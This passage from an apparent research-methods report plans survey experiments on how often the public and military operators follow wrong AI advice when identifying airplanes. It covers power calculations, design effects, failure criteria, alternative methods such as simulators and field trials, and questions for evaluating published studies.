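Participants first practise on 20 airplanes instead of five, so that luck has less influence on their skill scores. This takes a few more minutes but lets the researchers test reweighting. Before looking at the operators' other answers, they weight the public's responses so that the two groups' practice scores match, and file a prediction of the operators' error rate. If the prediction is accurate, they have some basis for reweighting future public surveys with similar tasks. If it is far off, skill alone does not account for the difference between the public and the operators.

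In the main part, each participant identifies 60 airplanes chosen at random from a pool of 200. If switching rates vary between pictures with a standard deviation of 10 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error from the choice of pictures is 10 / √200 = 0.7 points, compared with 3.2 for ten pictures. Somebody has to draw the 200 airplanes and check that a careful observer can identify each one. At 15 seconds each, the 60 rounds take 15 minutes, and some participants may tire or drop out.

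The researchers randomly assign participants to an AI that is right about 80% of the airplanes or one that is right about 95%. The screen states the true figure, and participants see the correct answer after each round, so they can also learn from experience. The researchers can then judge how much participants should rely on the advice and see whether they become less careful when errors are rare. But each participant receives only 12 wrong recommendations from the 80% AI or three from the 95% AI, whereas an AI that was right half the time would give them 30.

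In every round, the researchers record the participant's first answer, the advice and the final answer. They report how often participants switch answers, separately for rounds where the advice agrees with the first answer and rounds where it disagrees. In six extra rounds, participants receive no advice but may still change their answers, which the control condition in the original survey did not allow. These rounds add a minute or two and show how often people change their minds unprompted.

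Participants earn a fixed payment plus 10 cents for each correct final answer. If people get 80% of the 60 airplanes right, the bonuses cost $4.80 per person, or about $5,500 in total. Military rules may bar operators from accepting the money. The researchers would then need a reward that both groups can receive, since paying only the public would introduce another difference between the groups.

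Kahn and colleagues suggest that future studies also examine omission errors. A final block could show airplanes crossing a screen and ask participants to press a key for each hostile one. Half of the participants would have an AI that flags most hostile airplanes but misses a few, and the other half would have no AI. The AI's effect on omission errors is then:

Share of unflagged airplanes missed with the AI − share of the same airplanes missed without it

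This requires new software and perhaps ten more minutes. It also splits the operators into two groups of 70, which are large enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Skitka's flight simulator experiment.

### How many operators?

Kahn and colleagues' predicted rates of following wrong advice, 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%), provide rough values for planning. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 8% and 18% at the usual 5% threshold, each group must supply this many independent answers:

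(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.18 − 0.08)² = 173.4

Each operator supplies several answers, which are not independent. Suppose that operators' first answers are right five times in six, and that two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, as assumed earlier:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations per operator | 12 | 3 |
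| Wrong recommendations after a correct first answer | 10 | 2.5 |
| Design effect | 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 | 1 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 1.3 |
| Independent answers per operator | 10 / 2.8 = 3.6 | 2.5 / 1.3 = 1.9 |
| Operators needed | 49 | 91 |

That makes 140 operators, nearly two thirds of whom use the AI that seldom errs. Adding more rounds would help only up to a point, because an operator's answers never provide more information than 1 / 0.2 = 5 independent answers, however many rounds she completes. Each version of the AI therefore needs at least 35 operators. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the numbers in the last row would rise to 96 and 122.

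The planning values are also uncertain. If the true rates were 12% and 15%, the ends of the two intervals that are closest to each other, the study would need about 2,030 independent answers per group, or 569 operators for the less reliable AI alone.

The researchers must also register a rule for when the claim has failed. Let D be the public's error rate minus the operators' error rate, and suppose that a gap of less than five points is too small to matter. The results support the claim if the whole 95% interval for D is above zero for both versions of the AI. The claim fails if the whole interval is below five points for either version, even if that interval is also above zero. Any other result is inconclusive.

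A study large enough to confirm the claim may be too small to refute it. With 49 operators and 500 members of the public using the less reliable AI, the researchers would almost certainly detect a difference between 8% and 18%. But if both groups really follow wrong advice 18% of the time, and the public's first answers are right half the time, the standard error of D is about 3.1 points. To refute the claim, the estimate would then have to fall below 5 − 1.96 × 3.1, or about −1 point. The chance of that is only about 37%, and raising it to 80% would take about 190 operators. If the researchers can recruit only 49, they should say in advance that the study is much better at confirming the claim than at refuting it.

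### When is another method better?

Even this study would not show how often operators follow wrong advice on duty, because they would be answering a survey with no lives at stake and no other instruments to consult.

A simulator is better than a survey experiment for testing claims about attention over a long shift, or about how operators combine an AI's output with radar, radio and other information. It can also record where they look. But each operator may need hours of supervised time, so a simulator study will probably have fewer participants, which would make small effects harder to detect.

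When several people share a decision, a wargame can show how rank, argument and an opponent's moves affect reliance. Kahn and colleagues also suggest team-based laboratory experiments to test what happens when procedures instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Team studies need many participants, however. If each game produced one decision to accept or reject wrong advice, comparing an error rate of 8% in one kind of game with 18% in another would require 174 games of each kind.

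Researchers need a field trial to learn the actual rate of reliance in a particular organisation. A field trial works best when decisions are frequent, the right answer eventually becomes known, and withholding the AI's advice from some cases is ethical. These trials are slow when errors are rare. The operator in the earlier example, who sees one error every two weeks on average, would need 24 weeks to see the 12 wrong recommendations that a survey participant sees in 15 minutes. A survey experiment is still useful beforehand, for instance to choose which of five ways of displaying reliability to test in the field.

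### Questions for a published study

A reader can judge how far a study supports a claim about operators by asking:

- Which people, system, decision and setting does the claim concern? Egami and Hartman found that only 11% of the experimental studies in the American Political Science Review from 2015 to 2019 formally analysed external validity in the main text. None discussed the conditions under which generalising would be credible.
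- Did anyone who does the job take part? Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.
- How often was the advice right, and what did participants know about its accuracy? Seven of the 22 experiments simulated the AI, so its error rate may have little to do with that of any real system.
- Which rounds does the reported error rate count, and did participants answer before they saw the advice?
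- Could participants miss something because the system gave no prompt?
- What did they gain by being right, and could they check the advice if they tried?
- Which differences did the researchers assign at random, and which did they only observe?
- What result would have counted against the claim, and was the sample large enough to produce it?
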